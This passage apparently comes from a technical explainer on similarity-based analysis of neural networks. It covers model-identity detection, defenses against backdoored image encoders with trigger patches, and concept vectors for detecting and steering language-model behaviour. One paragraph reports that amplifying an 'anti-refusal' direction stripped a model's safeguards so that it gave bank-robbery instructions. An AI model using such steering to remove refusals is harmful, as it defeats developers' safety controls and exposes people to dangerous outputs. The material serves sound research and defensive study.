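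Zhang and colleagues also tried to evade detection by fine-tuning a model to lower its similarity to the original. The fine-tuning ruined the model, so they conclude that developers can't escape detection this way. But one failed attempt is limited evidence, and Davari and colleagues changed the CKA maps of small image networks almost at will with little loss of accuracy. The method also needs the suspect model's activations, so an outsider can't apply it to a model available only as an online service.

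### Detecting a tampered encoder

An image encoder turns a picture into a vector that other software can use, for example to classify the picture. An attacker who trains an encoder can build in a backdoor. The encoder then works normally unless a picture contains a trigger, such as a small patch, in which case it produces a vector close to those of a class the attacker chose. Someone who downloads the encoder usually can't inspect how it was trained.

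Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, look for backdoors by checking whether encoders agree. They build on Huh and colleagues' hypothesis that capable models converge on compatible representations. If encoders trained by different organizations normally agree about pictures, strong disagreement about one picture suggests tampering. To test whether encoders do normally agree, Chen and colleagues computed CKNNA with ten neighbors for eight models. The models that had learned to recognize image content agreed substantially, while untrained networks with the same designs scored below 0.01, so the agreement came from training.

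CKNNA can't detect the triggered pictures by itself, because it gives one score for a whole set of pictures and the defender has to judge each picture separately. Chen and colleagues therefore train a small network to compute an "energy", which is low when the suspect encoder's vector fits the vectors from several trusted encoders:

1. Pass one clean picture through the suspect encoder and the trusted encoders, such as DINOv2 and CLIP.
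2. Convert all the vectors to the same length and let a small transformer combine them.
3. Average the cosines between the suspect's converted vector and each of the trusted ones. A high average means low energy.
4. Train the network to give low energy to vectors from the same picture and high energy when the suspect's vector comes from a different picture.
5. When the encoder is in use, flag any picture whose energy exceeds a threshold.

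The training needs no labels or examples of the attack. Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal energy function, the average energy gap between mismatched and matched vectors is at least the mutual information between the suspect's vectors and the trusted ones. A mismatch is therefore easier to detect when the encoders share more information.

The proof covers vectors from a random other picture. A triggered picture may be harder to catch. If it shows a dog and the attacker's chosen class is also dogs, the false vector may fit the trusted ones quite well, although the attack then does less damage. Chen and colleagues tried more than ten attacks and report large gains over other defenses against several of them. They also trained a second version to repair suspicious vectors instead of just flagging them.

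The defense requires encoders that the user already trusts, and the simplest alternative is to use one of those instead of the suspect encoder. Checking the suspect encoder is worthwhile only if it does something that the trusted ones can't.

### Using similarity to prune or train a network

Layer pruning removes whole layers from a network so that it takes less computation to run. A high CKA across a group of layers can suggest which ones to remove, but as with the blocks in large ResNets, the layers have to be deleted to find out whether the network needs them. A high CKA between the pruned network and the original also doesn't prove that the pruned one still works. Zhang and colleagues removed up to 27 layers from Llama-2-7B, or up to 90 percent of its parameters, and could still use CKA to identify the original, even though the pruned models had become very bad at predicting text.

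Similarity can also serve as a training goal. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Their layers usually have different widths, so the student can't copy the teacher's activations directly, but it can learn to produce a similar Gram matrix.

The four-input example shows a risk of this approach. Suppose the teacher's layer is layer 1, which has three neurons, and the student's layer has only two. Layer 1 represents x₁ and x₂ strongly and the label weakly. The student gets the highest possible linear CKA, 0.985, by keeping x₁ and x₂ and dropping the label. If it keeps the label and one coordinate, its linear CKA can't exceed 0.72. A student trained only to match the teacher's similarities would lose the label, the one feature needed for the task. Adding the task error to the training objective would prevent this.

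### Training a kernel machine to find a concept

The uses so far apply a fixed kernel to the activations, without information about which features matter. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) instead learn the kernel from labeled examples. They use it to look for directions in a language model's activations that correspond to a concept chosen in advance, such as hallucination (stating something false as fact) or harmful content.

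They use a recursive feature machine (RFM), which repeatedly fits a kernel model and adjusts the kernel to emphasize the directions that matter most for its predictions. The kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)) / σ)

where x and x′ are activation vectors from one layer, σ is the bandwidth, and M is a matrix with one row and one column per neuron. M determines how much a difference in each direction counts. The procedure has six steps:

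1. Collect prompts with and without the concept, and record the last token's activations at every layer.
2. For each layer, start with M equal to the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally.
3. Fit a kernel regression f that predicts the concept label from the activations.
4. Compute the gradient of f at each training prompt, which shows how the prediction would respond to a small change in each neuron. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose and average the resulting matrices. The average becomes the new M.
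5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few times. The leading eigenvectors of the final M are the layer's concept vectors.
6. Project each prompt's activations onto the concept vectors of all layers, and train a final model on these projections to detect the concept.

In the four-input example, suppose the regression at layer 0 has learned the label f(x) = x₁x₂ exactly. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁). Averaging over the four inputs makes M the identity matrix, so both directions matter equally and neither is enough alone. At layer 2, the regression can use just the third neuron, and M has a single nonzero eigenvalue, for that neuron's direction. An RFM can therefore detect concepts that a linear probe can't, as at layer 0, but the final model must then be nonlinear too.

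This differs from comparing layers in two ways. First, the kernel adapts to the labels, so a good result doesn't mean the concept was prominent in the layer's original geometry. Second, M describes neurons, whereas a Gram matrix describes inputs, so M's eigenvectors are directions that a researcher can look for in new text or change inside the model.

### Does the kernel machine beat a linear probe?

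Beaglehole and colleagues tested their detectors on seven benchmarks. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each column gives the best of four variants, which used either the single best layer or a combination of layers.

| Benchmark | Measure | With RFM | Linear methods only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions | Accuracy | 93.8% | 93.5% |
| HaluEval, general | Accuracy | 84.6% | 84.0% |
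| FAVA (hallucinations) | Accuracy | 68.4% | 66.1% |
| HaluEval-Wild | Accuracy | 70.2% | 68.6% |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | F1 | 0.815 | 0.798 |
| ToxicChat | F1 | 0.729 | 0.687 |
| TruthGen (truthfulness) | F1 | 0.890 | 0.887 |

F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The kernel machine led on every benchmark, but usually by a small margin. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, the lead was smaller than the reported uncertainty of 4 to 5 points. Combining layers sometimes helped more than using the kernel. On the general HaluEval test, combining layers raised the accuracy of linear regression from 78.6 to 84.0 percent, and the best version with an RFM scored only 0.6 points higher.

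The probes did better in a later independent test. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) classified sentences from company reports and news articles by whether they concerned environmental, social or governance issues. The study used four language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each method.

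| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 95.1% | 92.2% | 86.3% |
| RFM concept vectors | 94.0% | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| Asking the model directly | 93.0% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| Word and word-pair frequencies | 88.3% | 86.5% | 85.6% |

The probes were more accurate than the concept vectors in every comparison, including when both methods used the same sentences. On governance, even word frequencies did better than the concept vectors.

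However, Hazenoot and colleagues used only part of Beaglehole and colleagues' method. They scored a sentence by the average cosine between its activations and the concept vectors, weighting every layer equally. Beaglehole and colleagues trained a final model to weight the projections, and Hazenoot and colleagues' probes also learned a weight for each layer. The comparison therefore shows that concept vectors alone detect concepts less well than a well-designed probe, but it leaves open whether the full kernel method would have done better. For someone who only needs to detect a concept, a linear probe is the sensible first choice because it is simpler and at least competitive.

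### Steering with concept vectors

Concept vectors can also steer a model, changing what it writes. Beaglehole and colleagues add a multiple of each layer's concept vector to that layer's activations while the model generates text. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) lists four methods besides RFM for finding such vectors: linear regression, logistic regression, principal component analysis, and taking the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

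Beaglehole and colleagues compared the same five methods on steering a model to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. Another language model, GPT-4o, rated the results. RFM vectors got the best ratings overall, and principal component analysis produced no valid translations. The researchers also ran 15 of the programs with the top rating, and 14 worked. All five methods did about equally well on translation between human languages, so the kernel method's advantage depends on the concept. Some of the other evidence for that advantage consists of selected examples, such as steering a model to talk about the football player Cam Newton instead of Isaac Newton.

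The research team published a larger study in *Science* in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the study covered 512 concepts, and finding and steering one required fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on a single graphics processor. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives the example of a "conspiracy theorist" concept, which the team found with 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 about other things. The same technique can remove safeguards. When the team strengthened an "anti-refusal" concept, a model gave instructions for robbing a bank.

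Beaglehole and colleagues regard it as an open question why a vector learned for detection should also work for steering. They point out that the direction that best separates two groups of activations can differ from the direction that would move one group onto the other. A vector that distinguishes English from Chinese is easy to find, but that alone gives no reason to expect that adding it to a model's activations would make the model translate.

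Steering provides causal evidence that a similarity score can't, because it shows that changing the activations along a direction changes the output. It doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction for the concept, since a large enough change could also affect the output by moving the activations to values that never occur in ordinary use.

### Kernel comparisons, probes and sparse autoencoders

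A probe or an RFM can find only concepts that the researcher has labeled. A sparse autoencoder works without labels by learning many directions, such that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. Researchers then name a direction by reading the texts in which it is active. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to test for, but someone has to search through a long list of directions to find them.

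Both approaches have trouble when a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains that a linear model may then be unable to recover a concept, even if the layer encodes it linearly. Suppose three concepts add (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) to the activations of two neurons. Activations of (1, 1) could mean that the third concept is present alone or that the first two are present together. A weighted sum of the neurons that is zero for each of the first two concepts is also zero for the third, so it can't detect the third. A method that assumes few concepts are active at once would choose the third concept alone, which is a reasonable guess but can be wrong.

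A kernel comparison doesn't require labels or divide the activations into concepts. It can also compare networks of different widths, whereas a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on one network generally can't process the activations of another. This makes it useful for deciding which layers to examine when a researcher has two models, dozens of layers and no particular concept in mind.

The Gram matrices can also narrow the search further than the CKA score does. In the four-input example, the difference between the Gram matrices of layers 0 and 1 is exactly ¼·yyᵀ, and its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is the label pattern. The layers' CKA of 0.985 alone would suggest that nothing important changed. In a real network, many small changes would overlap, and a researcher would first have to put the two matrices on the same scale, but the leading eigenvectors of the difference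 would still show which inputs moved apart or together the most.

An eigenvector of this kind only orders the inputs, so the researcher still has to read those at its two extremes and guess what distinguishes them. The researcher can then train a probe on that guess to check whether it holds for new inputs, and a sparse autoencoder may help find a better guess. To find out whether the feature affects what the model does, the researcher has to change the feature and observe the output.
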